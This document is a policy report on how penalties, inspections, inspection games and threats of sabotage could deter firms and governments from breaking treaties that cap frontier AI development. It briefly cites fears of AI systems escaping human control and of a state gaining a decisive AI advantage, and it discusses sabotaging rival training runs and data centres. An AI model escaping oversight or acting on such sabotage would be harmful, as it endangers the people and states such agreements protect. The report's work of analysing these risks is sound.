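# Deterring companies and deterring states from breaking AI agreements

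## Who could break an AI agreement and which law binds them

An AI agreement is a binding international agreement that limits how states and companies may develop or use advanced artificial intelligence (AI). No agreement that caps AI development is in force. Researchers and campaigners have drafted several since 2023, because they fear that very capable systems could escape human control or help someone make biological weapons, and because no country or company that slows down alone can count on its rivals to do the same. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed these drafts and found that most of them regulate compute, the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. These drafts set a threshold for computation and impose rules on any training run that exceeds it. The highest proposed threshold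 is ten thousand times the lowest.

Private companies do much of the work that an AI agreement would restrict. Frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the most capable level, include OpenAI in the United States and DeepSeek in China. They cannot sign a treaty, and they often depend on cloud providers for their chips. A violation could start with a company's board, a cloud provider that asks its customers few questions, or a defence ministry. A company considering a violation has to think about prosecutors, regulators and its own staff, while a government answers for one only to other governments.

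### How a treaty reaches a company

A treaty binds the states that join it. In most countries, people and companies commit no offence by doing what a treaty forbids until the country's legislature has turned the rule into domestic law, a step called national implementation. After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed an implementation act in 1998 and the Department of Commerce issued regulations for American companies. Congress implemented the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, by amending the Clean Air Act.

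*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites both laws as precedents for AI. The paper contains a draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers regard superintelligence built with today's methods as a threat to human survival. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

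Together, the draft's rules would outlaw the core of a frontier developer's business. The draft bans any training run of more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a chip performs. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about three times that amount. Runs above 10^22 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors present at the training facility. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored building. The draft also restricts research into more efficient chips and better training methods, because better methods let a developer reach the same capability with less compute.

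The duties nonetheless fall on states. Each party promises to stay within the limits itself, and it "prohibits and prevents" banned research by any entity within its jurisdiction. A legislature can prohibit an activity with one statute, but to prevent it a government needs inspectors, prosecutors and the will to use them, so a state with a strict law and no enforcement would be in breach. It is less clear how far the duty to prevent goes, and the draft's list of definitions does not include the word "prevent". On a literal reading, a state would be in breach each time a small group evaded a diligent police force, while a milder reading would require only serious effort.

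The draft requires each party to create or empower a domestic agency that penalises researchers and organisations for restricted research. The penalties must be proportionate to the violation and large enough to act as "a sufficient deterrent", and the party must change its statutes if the agency lacks the power to impose them. What counts as sufficient is an empirical question that the draft leaves open. Each legislature would choose between fines, lost licences and prison terms, so two parties could both claim to comply while one jailed offenders and the other imposed a fine that a rich company could absorb. Scher and colleagues note that penalties may need to be severe, and cite the fines and imprisonment in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 for unauthorised disclosures. They also suggest that parties might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against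 humanity. The penalty clause covers only research. The article on training runs obliges a state not to permit oversized ones but has no penalty clause.

National law would also have to bind cloud providers and chip sellers, not just developers, because the draft forbids parties to fund or host banned research or to supply it with chips. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft, these duties would still apply to people and firms that moved to a country outside the agreement, so a researcher who moved there would still risk arrest. That country would have no obligations under a treaty it had not joined, and a company based there might break no local law. The coalition would have to pressure such a country by withholding chips and banning imports of its AI services, and turn to sabotage if that failed.

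When a party fails in its own duty, the matter passes from courts to diplomacy. Any other party may raise a concern, and the accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, can then demand extra monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. The Council takes these decisions by consensus, and the draft makes no exception for an accused member, so either country could block a finding against itself or a short-notice inspection of its own sites. Enforcement between the two therefore depends on what each is willing to do to the other. The draft lets a party with credible evidence take Protective Actions alone as a last resort, and the Council reviews them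 afterwards.

### Three kinds of violator

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) took the MIRI draft as a starting point and asked how governments could check compliance with its research rules. The answer depends on who is cheating. A covert state project is good at secrecy and may have secret data centres, and inspectors may not know it exists. Established organisations such as OpenAI and DeepSeek are highly skilled, but inspectors know where to find them and they generally obey the law. Rogue academics and other small groups may act from ideology. They have few resources, and Scher expects them to advance slowly or through some new approach to AI, if at all.

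Scher favours monitoring the established organisations with automated checks, such as AI tools that screen a company's code for forbidden experiments. Whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would probably be the most effective methods against covert projects. Small groups are hard for inspectors to detect. Scher cites an estimate by Peter Barnett, also of MIRI, that developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips, or the equivalent, for about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. A small group would need far more compute to test its ideas at scale, which would make it easier to detect.

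Scher argues that a legal ban would still change behaviour even where detection is poor, because penalties could plausibly include prison sentences and investors would withdraw from an illegal field. Scher estimates that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative and sensitive to how credible enforcement is. The estimate covers the whole field, so even if total effort fell that far, one well-funded project could continue under a government's protection.

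### The violator and its government

A violator's size and secrecy determine how hard it is to find. Who can punish it depends on its relationship with its own government. DeepSeek or OpenAI could break an agreement in defiance of its government, with the government's tacit approval, or on the government's orders, and the consequences would be quite different in each case.

A firm acting alone breaks the law of its own state, and that state is willing to enforce it. Shielding occurs when a state knowingly fails to investigate, punish or hand over a firm that breaks the agreement. Under state direction, the state goes further and instructs the firm to break the agreement, or controls the firm while it does so. A government can also break the agreement directly, through a military laboratory or an intelligence agency.

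| Situation | What the violator stands to lose | Who can impose the loss |
|---|---|---|
| A firm acting alone | Money, its licence, access to chips and customers; managers and engineers may lose their liberty | Prosecutors, regulators and courts at home; suppliers and cloud providers; foreign states where the firm has assets or sales |
| A firm its state shields | Foreign markets, foreign chips, assets abroad and its executives' freedom to travel; the state risks sanctions | Other states, and companies under their jurisdiction |
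| A firm its state directs | The same foreign losses for the firm; the state risks sanctions, its AI hardware and, at the extreme, an attack on its data centres | Other states, against both the firm and the government |
| A state's own project | Trade, access to chips, the hardware itself, and the restraint of rivals who may resume their own programmes | Other states only |

Scher's rogue academics belong in the top row if their government is looking for them. A company in a country outside the agreement is in much the same position as a shielded firm, although its government breaks no promise by leaving it alone. For a directed firm, threats at home encourage violations, since a manager who refuses the order may have more to fear from the government than one who obeys. International law has its own rules on when a firm's acts count as a state's, and other governments would have to apply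 them on incomplete evidence. Outside observers may be unable to tell a slow investigation from a sham one for months.

A state that breaks an AI agreement risks losing its rivals' restraint, a deterrent with no counterpart in company law. Each member gives up some AI progress in return for the same sacrifice by others. If a state cheats and the others find out, they may try to stop its project. The MIRI Technical Governance Team warns that they may also abandon the agreement and join the race, especially if they have their own hardware and doubt that sabotage will work. That prospect should worry a government that fears a race, but one that expects to win may not worry.

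### Detection, response and the expected penalty

A threat of punishment deters only if someone is likely to notice the violation and then act on it. Detection probability is the chance that a violation is discovered in time to matter. Learning of a secret training run a year after the developer has finished and copied the model, for example, does not count. Response probability is the chance that a discovered violation is stopped and punished. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that it is imposed.

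In a hypothetical case, inspectors discover half of all violations in time, and the authorities punish one in five of those. A violator then has a 10% chance of being punished, so a $1 billion fine deters it as much as a certain loss of $100 million would, if it considers only the expected loss. Better inspections could at most double that expected loss, while punishing every discovered violation would multiply it by five.

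The weakest part of deterrence differs between the situations in the table. When a firm acts alone, the main doubt is usually whether anyone will find out, since its government wants to punish it. A shielded firm may operate openly, with a known address and a published model, and still face no penalty at home, so more inspectors would not help. With a secret state project, the chances of detection and punishment may both be low, and states that do respond risk war.

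### What is in force in November 2026

Scholefield and colleagues noted in early 2025 that many international initiatives on AI relied on voluntary commitments or broadly defined principles. The one treaty on their list, the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, sets no ceiling on AI development. Some domestic AI laws carry fines, but there is no international cap for them to implement.

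The companies' newest commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. The signatories say they "believe each company should implement" four layers of controls and audits. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former official of the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States, compares the accord with the agreements that the committee negotiates with companies. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. A government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" because nobody can prove a breach of such wording. The accord uses the firmer word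 "will" only in a promise to meet regularly and work on standards.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to Nautilus, the law professor Kimberlee Weatherall objected that it lets companies define safety on their own terms and sets out no consequences for a breach. The accord says that it may make sense to codify its steps into law over time. Until that happens, there is no penalty under the accord, so the expected penalty for a breach is zero however closely anyone monitors the companies. The accord also sets no limit on the pace or scale of development.

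Between governments, the main development is a dialogue between the United States and China. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in late September that the two sides would meet by November. China also spoke well of the dialogue, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described the agenda for a meeting in Shenzhen on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit of 18 and 19 November. He expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed on a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He mentioned no limit on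 development. Trump had said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Even an alert channel depends on national implementation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before either government could pass on reports of serious incidents, it would need a domestic system requiring its large AI companies to report them. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. On 17 November, the day before that month's summit was due to open, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November,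 but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

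## What models say it takes to deter a company

Economists who study deterrence usually start from a model that Gary Becker published in 1968, reprinted in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974). It covers every kind of offence, including murder, tax evasion and traffic violations. In the model, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else. People break the law if they expect to gain more from doing so than from the best alternative use of the same time and resources.

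An offender does not know in advance whether the punishment will come. Becker writes p for the chance of conviction, Y for the income from the offence and f for the punishment, expressed in money. The expected value of committing the offence is then

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U converts money into satisfaction, so that the formula can allow for people who dislike or enjoy risk. An increase in either p or f makes the offence less attractive. Y includes rewards other than money, so a researcher who longs to be first with a discovery would count that as income too.

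Becker's p combines the probability of detection with the probability of a response. In the calculations below, p is the probability of detection alone, and the starting assumption is that the authorities punish every violation they discover.

### Two break-even conditions

Suppose a firm cares only about the average amount of money it can expect, which economists call being risk-neutral. It would gain g by breaking an AI agreement. If inspectors discover the violation, it pays a fine F but keeps the gain. Its expected profit is g − pF, so the violation stops paying when

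p ≥ g/F

If the fine is smaller than the gain, the fraction is greater than 1, so no detection probability can deter the firm. Even if inspectors watched every chip it owned, the firm would still profit from breaking the agreement after paying the fine.

Becker's formula lets the offender keep the gain, but a regulator might take it away, for example by making the firm delete an illegally trained model. The firm then earns g only if nobody discovers the violation, which has a chance of 1 − p, and loses F otherwise. The violation stops paying when pF is at least (1 − p)g, or

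p ≥ g/(g + F)

Any fine above zero makes this fraction smaller than 1, so some detection probability will always be high enough.

In practice a regulator could probably remove only part of the gain. Engineers would remember what they had learned from a banned training run, and someone might have kept a copy of the model. If discovery removes a share s of the gain, the condition for deterrence becomes p ≥ g/(sg + F). Even certain detection then deters the company only if s is at least 1 − F/g.

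### A $5 billion violation

A hypothetical frontier developer has annual revenue of $40 billion, which would put it among the largest in 2026. It could gain $5 billion by secretly training a model above the permitted size, though this figure is an assumption and the real gain could be much smaller or larger. A fine of 3% of revenue, the maximum rate for developers of general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act, would be $1.2 billion.

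If the developer keeps the gain, it ends up $3.8 billion ahead even when discovery is certain. If discovery also removes all of the gain, the break-even detection probability is 5/(5 + 1.2), or about 0.81, so inspectors would have to catch more than four in five such violations in time. If discovery removes less than 76% of the gain, no detection probability is high enough to deter the developer.

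If discovery instead cost the firm $50 billion in lost business rather than a fine, because customers left or a government withdrew its licence, the break-even probability would fall to 5/(5 + 50), or about 0.09. The $50 billion is also an assumption, and it exceeds a full year's revenue.

| Assumed gain | Fine of $1.2 billion, firm keeps the gain | Fine of $1.2 billion, firm loses the gain | $50 billion in lost business, firm loses the gain |
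|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| $5 billion | No probability suffices | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| $20 billion | No probability suffices | 0.94 | 0.29 |

These figures are too low if the authorities sometimes discover a violation and do nothing. If they respond to a discovery with probability r, then p times r has to reach the threshold. If they act on only one discovery in five, the 0.09 in the table rises to 0.45, and the 0.81 rises above 1, which is impossible to reach. Lost business depends less on official action than a fine does, because some customers might leave without waiting for a regulator.

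### Fines in current AI laws

Current AI laws punish developers for failures such as not publishing a safety plan or not reporting a serious incident, so they would not punish the violation in the example. But their maximum fines show how large a penalty legislators have so far been willing to threaten frontier developers with.

Article 101 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The infringement must be intentional or negligent. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows the state's attorney general to seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that New York's legislature passed in June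 2025 would have allowed penalties ten times as large.

| Law | Maximum fine for a firm with $40 billion in revenue | Share of annual revenue | Time the firm needs to take in that much revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | $1.2 billion | 3% | 11 days |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.0025% | 13 minutes |
| New York, RAISE Act | $3 million for a repeat violation | 0.0075% | 39 minutes |

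If an AI agreement relied on fines the size of California's, $1 million per violation, a prosecutor would have to prove 5,000 violations to cancel a company's $5 billion gain. If the company had a 50% chance of being caught, a state law such as Illinois's SB 315 would need a $10 billion fine to deter it by fine alone.

The EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue grows with a company's sales, which makes it by far the most serious of these threats to a large developer. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing faces a maximum of only €15 million. The Commission's power under Article 93 to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model may matter more, although it removes only the part of the gain that comes from the European market.

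*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national registries of advanced models, with fines as a secondary deterrent. Developers would have to register a model before releasing it, and businesses that use such models would have to check that they are registered. An unregistered model would then lose many of its paying users, so the developer would have less to gain from hiding it. Developers who failed to comply would also be fined a percentage of their annual turnover. The scheme would not affect a company that never releases its model and uses it privately to speed up its own research, because such a company has no customers to lose.

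### Certainty against severity

If fines are too small, Becker's model at first seems to imply that governments should raise them enormously. A risk-neutral offender responds only to the expected penalty, so a government could halve the detection probability, double the fine and leave the number of offences unchanged. This would save money, because inspectors, judges and juries are expensive, while a fine only transfers money from the offender to everyone else. The cheapest policy would be a very small chance of a very large fine. Becker suggests that this saving helps explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few criminals and punished them harshly.

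The fine needed for deterrence becomes absurdly large when detection is unlikely. If the chance of detection is 1%, a government would need to threaten a $500 billion fine to deter the developer from a violation that gains it $5 billion, assuming it keeps the gain even if caught. That fine is more than twelve years of the developer's revenue. Becker also notes that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very severe. A higher fine would then reduce the response probability, so the expected penalty might not rise.

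Polinsky and Shavell (1979), in *The Optimal Tradeoff Between the Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, showed that the case for rare, enormous fines depends on attitudes to risk. If people dislike risk, the threat of such a fine burdens everyone who might incur it, and society may do better with smaller fines and more frequent detection. Under an AI agreement, this matters most for honest mistakes. A laboratory might miscalculate how much computation a training run would take, or rent chips to a customer who lied about their use. A $500 billion fine would discourage careful firms from lawful research near the limit and give anyone who crossed it by accident a strong reason to hide the violation.

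Severe fines for small offences also weaken the deterrent against big ones. If a training run slightly over the limit and one a thousand times over it would both bankrupt the company, a company that has already broken the rule loses nothing more by going further. The US Constitution also forbids excessive fines, and both the EU's AI Act and MIRI's draft treaty require proportionate ones.

People with experience of the courts commonly believe that offenders respond more to the chance of punishment than to its size. Becker shows that if a 10% rise in the chance deters more than a 10% rise in the punishment, offenders must on balance enjoy risk, because risk-averse offenders would respond more to the punishment. He cites estimates by Smigel and Ehrlich that the chance of punishment usually had the larger effect on seven serious crimes in American states. Those crimes included murder, burglary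 and car theft, so the estimates are weak evidence about company boards. A start-up whose investors accept a high chance of failure for a small chance of a huge profit may behave like Becker's risk-lovers, but an established company with steady profits may not.

In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) apply to AI law the claim that the certainty of punishment matters far more than its severity, citing a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin. They conclude that governments may get more from investing in monitoring than from increasing statutory penalties. They also argue that well-publicised enforcement against one company can deter others by raising the chance of punishment they expect. Companies have to guess the probability of detection because they cannot observe it.

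Their advice works only if the penalty is already large enough. They acknowledge that a company may treat a small fine as a cost of doing business, and the $1.2 billion fine in the example is small compared with the developer's $5 billion gain. If the developer keeps that gain, spending on inspectors achieves nothing until legislators raise the fine above it or find a way to take it away. Once lost business puts $50 billion at risk, better monitoring becomes worthwhile, because raising the chance of detection from 5% to 10% would make the violation unprofitable on average.

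### Firms that cannot pay

A company cannot lose more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) uses a model of accidents to show how this affects incentives. A party is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full what a court orders. Someone with $30,000 who faces liability of $100,000 behaves as if the liability were $30,000. Similarly, an electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because most of those losses would fall on other people.

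In Shavell's model, a firm can reduce the chance of an accident by taking care, which costs it something. If it must pay for every accident it causes, a firm with very few assets takes no care, and above a certain level of assets, care increases with wealth. Firms behave better under a negligence rule, which makes them pay only if they took less care than the law requires. A firm that meets this standard escapes all liability, so it may take the required care even when its assets are smaller than the harm it could cause.

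A limit on training runs works much like a negligence rule, because a developer that stays below the limit owes nothing. It therefore deters poor firms better than a law that only requires compensation after a disaster. After the disaster that MIRI's researchers fear, no company could pay the full damages, and there might be no court left to collect them. In Shavell's model, injurers always face liability after an accident, but a firm that breaks an AI agreement may escape notice, which weakens the deterrent further.

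If a start-up has $2 billion of its own and could gain $5 billion by breaking the rules, the most a fine can take is the gain and the original $2 billion. The break-even detection probability is therefore 5/(5 + 2), or about 0.71, whether the fine is $10 billion or $500 billion. A rich company could limit its losses in the same way by running the forbidden project through a subsidiary that owns little and rents its chips, unless the law makes the parent pay.

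Shavell (2005) examined minimum asset requirements, which would allow only parties with enough to lose to engage in a dangerous activity. The start-up would need $45 billion at stake to bring its break-even probability down to 0.10. Few companies could meet such a requirement, and it would exclude small laboratories that intended to obey the law.

Compulsory insurance would let smaller firms take part. Poorer firms have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. In the 1986 paper, someone with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses that would otherwise fall on others. But insurance weakens a firm's incentive to take care if the insurer cannot observe its conduct. Shavell expects insurers to find equipment easier to check than behaviour. An insurer could probably count a developer's chips, but would struggle to know which experiments its staff ran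 on them. Insurers also commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing, so insurance is better suited to accidents than to secret training runs.

### Managers, delay and races

The conditions assume that whoever decides to break the agreement also pays the fine, but in a company managers decide and owners pay. Suppose a manager would receive a $20 million bonus if a secret model succeeded, but would forfeit the bonus and lose $10 million in future pay if someone discovered the violation. The manager would gain on average unless the probability of detection were above 20/(20 + 10), or about 0.67. The owners, with $50 billion of business at risk, would lose on average if it were above 0.09. At a probability of 0.3, the owners would lose $11.5 billion on average and the manager would gain $11 million. Owners can narrow this gap by deferring bonuses for several years, provided they know what the manager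 is doing.

Prison punishes the manager directly. Becker measures its cost to the offender as lost earnings plus the value the offender places on lost freedom and consumption. A sentence of a given length therefore tends to cost a highly paid AI researcher more than it costs someone on an average wage.

Delay weakens any penalty, so appeals and slow investigations make a fine less of a deterrent even if the company eventually pays in full. A company that expects a 20% annual return values a loss of $50 billion in five years at about $20 billion today. If it receives its $5 billion gain immediately, the break-even probability is about 0.25, compared with 0.10 if the loss were also immediate.

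A developer in a race might expect never to face a penalty that hurts. It might win and become so rich or so important to its government that nobody would dare to punish it, or it might fail and have nothing left to take. If it sees a 90% chance that one of these will happen before any penalty arrives, only one discovery in ten would lead to a punishment that hurts, and the break-even probability in the $50 billion case rises from 0.09 to 0.91. A company close to bankruptcy is already in this position, because its assets are almost gone and one successful model could save it.

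Becker's offender compares the crime with the best lawful alternative, and in a race that alternative gets worse if competitors are cheating. Suppose the developer expects to lose $15 billion to a rival's secret model if it stays within the limit. Breaking the agreement would protect that $15 billion and earn another $5 billion, so the gain from cheating rises from $5 billion to $20 billion. The break-even probability rises from 0.09 to 0.29, although the penalty and the technology haven't changed. Each company's willingness to obey therefore depends partly on whether it believes inspectors would catch the others.

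## What models say it takes to deter a state

A government that secretly breaks an AI agreement expects an advantage over its rivals if the project works, and trouble with them if they find out. Becker's comparison of gain and punishment still applies, but the gain may be control over other countries, and no court sets the punishment.

G is the value of the advantage, and q is the probability that the covert project delivers it. The most dangerous case is a decisive advantage, a lead in AI large enough for its holder to impose its will on rivals. L is what the government loses if its rivals catch the project and respond, which could include trade, chips and data centres. As before, p is the probability of detection and r is the probability of a response.

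Rivals catch and answer the project with probability p × r, and the government then loses L. Otherwise it gains qG on average. If complying is worth zero, breaking the agreement stops paying when prL is at least (1 − pr)qG, or

p × r ≥ qG/(qG + L)

The condition for deterring a state has the same form as the one for a company that loses its gain when its violation is discovered. It assumes that the response comes early enough to stop the project.

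### How large a prize detection can deter

Only the ratio of G to L matters, so the units are arbitrary. In the table, r is 0.8, meaning that rivals act on four in five discoveries.

| Prize | G | L | q | p × r needed | p needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest and certain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Huge and certain | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.13 (impossible) |
| Huge but unlikely | 9 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

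When the prize is huge and certain, even inspectors who detected every project could not deter the government. It would still have a one-in-five chance of winning 9, which outweighs a four-in-five chance of losing 1. With r at 0.8, deterrence is possible only if qG is at most four times L. If inspectors detected half of all such projects, L would have to rise from 1 to 13.5 to deter the government.

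Lowering the chance that a government's project works (q) from 1 to 0.2 makes deterrence possible again, though inspectors would need to catch four projects in five. Export controls on chips and better protection of research secrets can therefore deter a government by making its project less likely to work, even if they never expose anyone.

Rivals have to guess all these numbers. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) treats verification as a game in which one side does not know how much the other values cheating. Suppose q is 0.2 and a government's rivals think G could be anywhere from 1 to 9. If they design inspections for the middle value, 5, they will aim for a p of 0.63, which is too low to deter a government that puts G at 9.

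Suspicion of rivals raises the required p for a government, as it does for a company in a race. If a government thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival is cheating successfully, and would lose 1 in that case unless it cheated too, the required p rises from 0.63 to 0.81 even for the modest prize.

### Detection in time

Inspectors may get several chances to find a long project. If they have a 20% chance of finding it each year, independent of the other years, they have a 59% chance of finding it within four years (1 − 0.8⁴). But if the government has hidden the project where the inspectors' methods cannot reach, four years of searching would be little better than one.

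Only inspections before the project succeeds count, because a government with a decisive advantage could protect its data centres and ignore sanctions. If the project takes one year, p is 20% however long inspectors keep looking. If rivals need a year to agree on a response and carry it out, a four-year project leaves only three useful years of inspection, which lowers p from 59% to 49%.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, bases its detection deadlines on how quickly a state could turn each material into bomb parts. Inspectors aim to detect a diversion within one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still inside spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium. They try not to miss the diversion of a "significant quantity", which is roughly enough for a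 first bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. The agency's sampling plans have conventionally used detection probabilities between 20% and 90%, depending on the material, and a false alarm rate of at most 5%.

If r is 0.8, a p of 0.9 would deter a government as long as qG was no more than about 2.6 times L. But the IAEA's 90% applies to material that a state has declared and inspectors can measure. An AI inspectorate would worry more about undeclared data centres.

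*Timely inspection and deterrence* defines the "critical time" as the longest delay after a violation at which detecting it is still useful, and models inspections as a game in which inspectors try to find violations before that deadline. For example, if inspectors make one surprise visit a year and have to find a violation within three months, the visit has about a 25% chance of falling within that period. With a deadline of one week, the chance is about 2%.

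American officials have also used a standard without numbers. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Ronald Reagan, explained it in 1988 to senators considering the treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. He said verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and "deny the other side the benefit of the violation". Verification could therefore be effective even if inspectors missed a few hidden missiles, since a few would gain the Soviet Union little.

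Under an AI agreement, governments would have to decide how much hidden compute counts as significant and keep lowering that threshold as developers learned to do more with fewer chips. Nitze's standard also requires an effective response. The United States could respond to hidden missiles by deploying its own, but a country that discovers it is a year behind in AI may be unable to catch up.

### Inspectors and violators as players

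So far p has been a fixed number, but inspectors choose when to look, and violators take that into account. Game theorists study this with inspection games. *Applications of inspection games* (Avenhaus, 2004) defines one as a model in which an inspector wants to deter violations or, failing that, detect them as soon as possible, while the other party may want to break the rules without being caught. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) looks for inspection schemes that would ideally lead a calculating opponent to obey.

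In a small example, a state gains 1 by cheating at a site if no inspector comes and loses 1 if one does. The inspectors lose 1 by visiting and 20 by missing a violation. The state would cheat if they never came, but if they always came, it would obey and the visits would seem wasteful. In equilibrium, the inspectors come half the time and the state cheats 5% of the time, which is just often enough to make a visit worthwhile.

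Tripling the state's penalty in this example does not reduce cheating, because the inspectors now need to visit only a quarter of the time and cut back accordingly. The state still cheats 5% of the time. Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, derives a similar paradox in which inspectors use verification technology less often as it improves. The inspectors can avoid this problem by committing to a rate of visits. If a treaty obliges them to visit slightly more than half the time, whatever they think of the state's intentions, the state does better by obeying. An AI inspectorate would therefore need a budget that governments could not cut after a few years without detected violations.

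Good inspections can also make suspicious evidence harder to interpret. O'Neill points out in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* that a more reliable system gives inspectors more reason to trust an alarm, but it also gives the state less reason to cheat, which makes a real violation less likely. Suppose a weak system catches 60% of violations and has a false alarm rate of 5%, and the state cheats one year in five. An alarm then has a 75% chance of being genuine. If a better system catches 90% with the same false alarm rate, and the state responds by cheating only one year in fifty, that chance falls to 27%. The better system deters more, but other governments may hesitate to punish a state based on a single alarm.

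### Mutual assured AI malfunction

If the prize is huge and certain, better inspection is not enough, and rivals must raise L or r or lower q. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose doing this by threatening sabotage. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded.

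Hendrycks and his co-authors think great powers are already in this situation because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. Rivals could start with espionage, then covertly interfere with training runs, then launch cyberattacks, and bomb data centres if those steps failed. To keep the threat stable, governments would make these steps clear to each other, build data centres away from cities and allow inspections, so that rivals could tell a destabilising project from ordinary business.

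Sabotage could raise r because a government that would never bomb a rival might be willing to corrupt the rival's training run, and could do so without asking an international council. But even if r rose from 0.8 to 0.95, inspectors would still have to catch about 95% of projects when G is 9, L is 1 and success is certain. To deter a state, sabotage would therefore need either near-perfect intelligence or a much larger loss for the violator.

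TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* gives some support to the claim that sabotage is easy. It described a 2025 report which argued that relatively cheap attacks could disable leading American data centres for months. The report also warned that attackers could steal the models inside or spy on them, which would help a rival find out what a project was doing. But a government that still has its model and its researchers can resume work after a few months.

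Critics at MIRI, RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy doubt that states could observe each other's progress well enough, according to a summary on the reference site Longterm Wiki. A dangerous advance might come from new software in a data centre that looks the same as before. The critics also object that the red lines are unclear and that attacks could escalate. A state could mistake an attack on its data centre for the start of a war.

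MAIM's defenders reply that it describes the existing strategic situation and can serve as a basis for cooperation and verification. But states that can already sabotage one another may still misjudge when to do it, so the threat would not become reliable until verification improved. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a defence of the proposal, accepts that nobody can robustly deter non-state groups and recommends keeping large amounts of compute away from them.

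### Plan A's threat to destroy compute

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author contributed to the scenario, the two countries could trace an estimated 98.5% of existing chips and move them to data centres that both sides audit. The group assumes that a cheating government hides the other 1.5%, and calculates that a hidden project of this size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

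Each country also puts its computing power within its rival's reach. As Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes it, American data centres would be in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and their chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from China. Chinese data centres would be in Canada, under the same threat from the United States. If either country broke the deal, the other would destroy the violator's data centres and could expect to lose its own.

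This would greatly increase L. If losing its data centres raised the violator's L from 1 to 9, the p needed to deter it from seeking a huge and certain prize would fall from an impossible 1.13 to 0.63. This assumes that r stays at 0.8, which Forethought, a research organisation broadly sympathetic to the plan, doubts.

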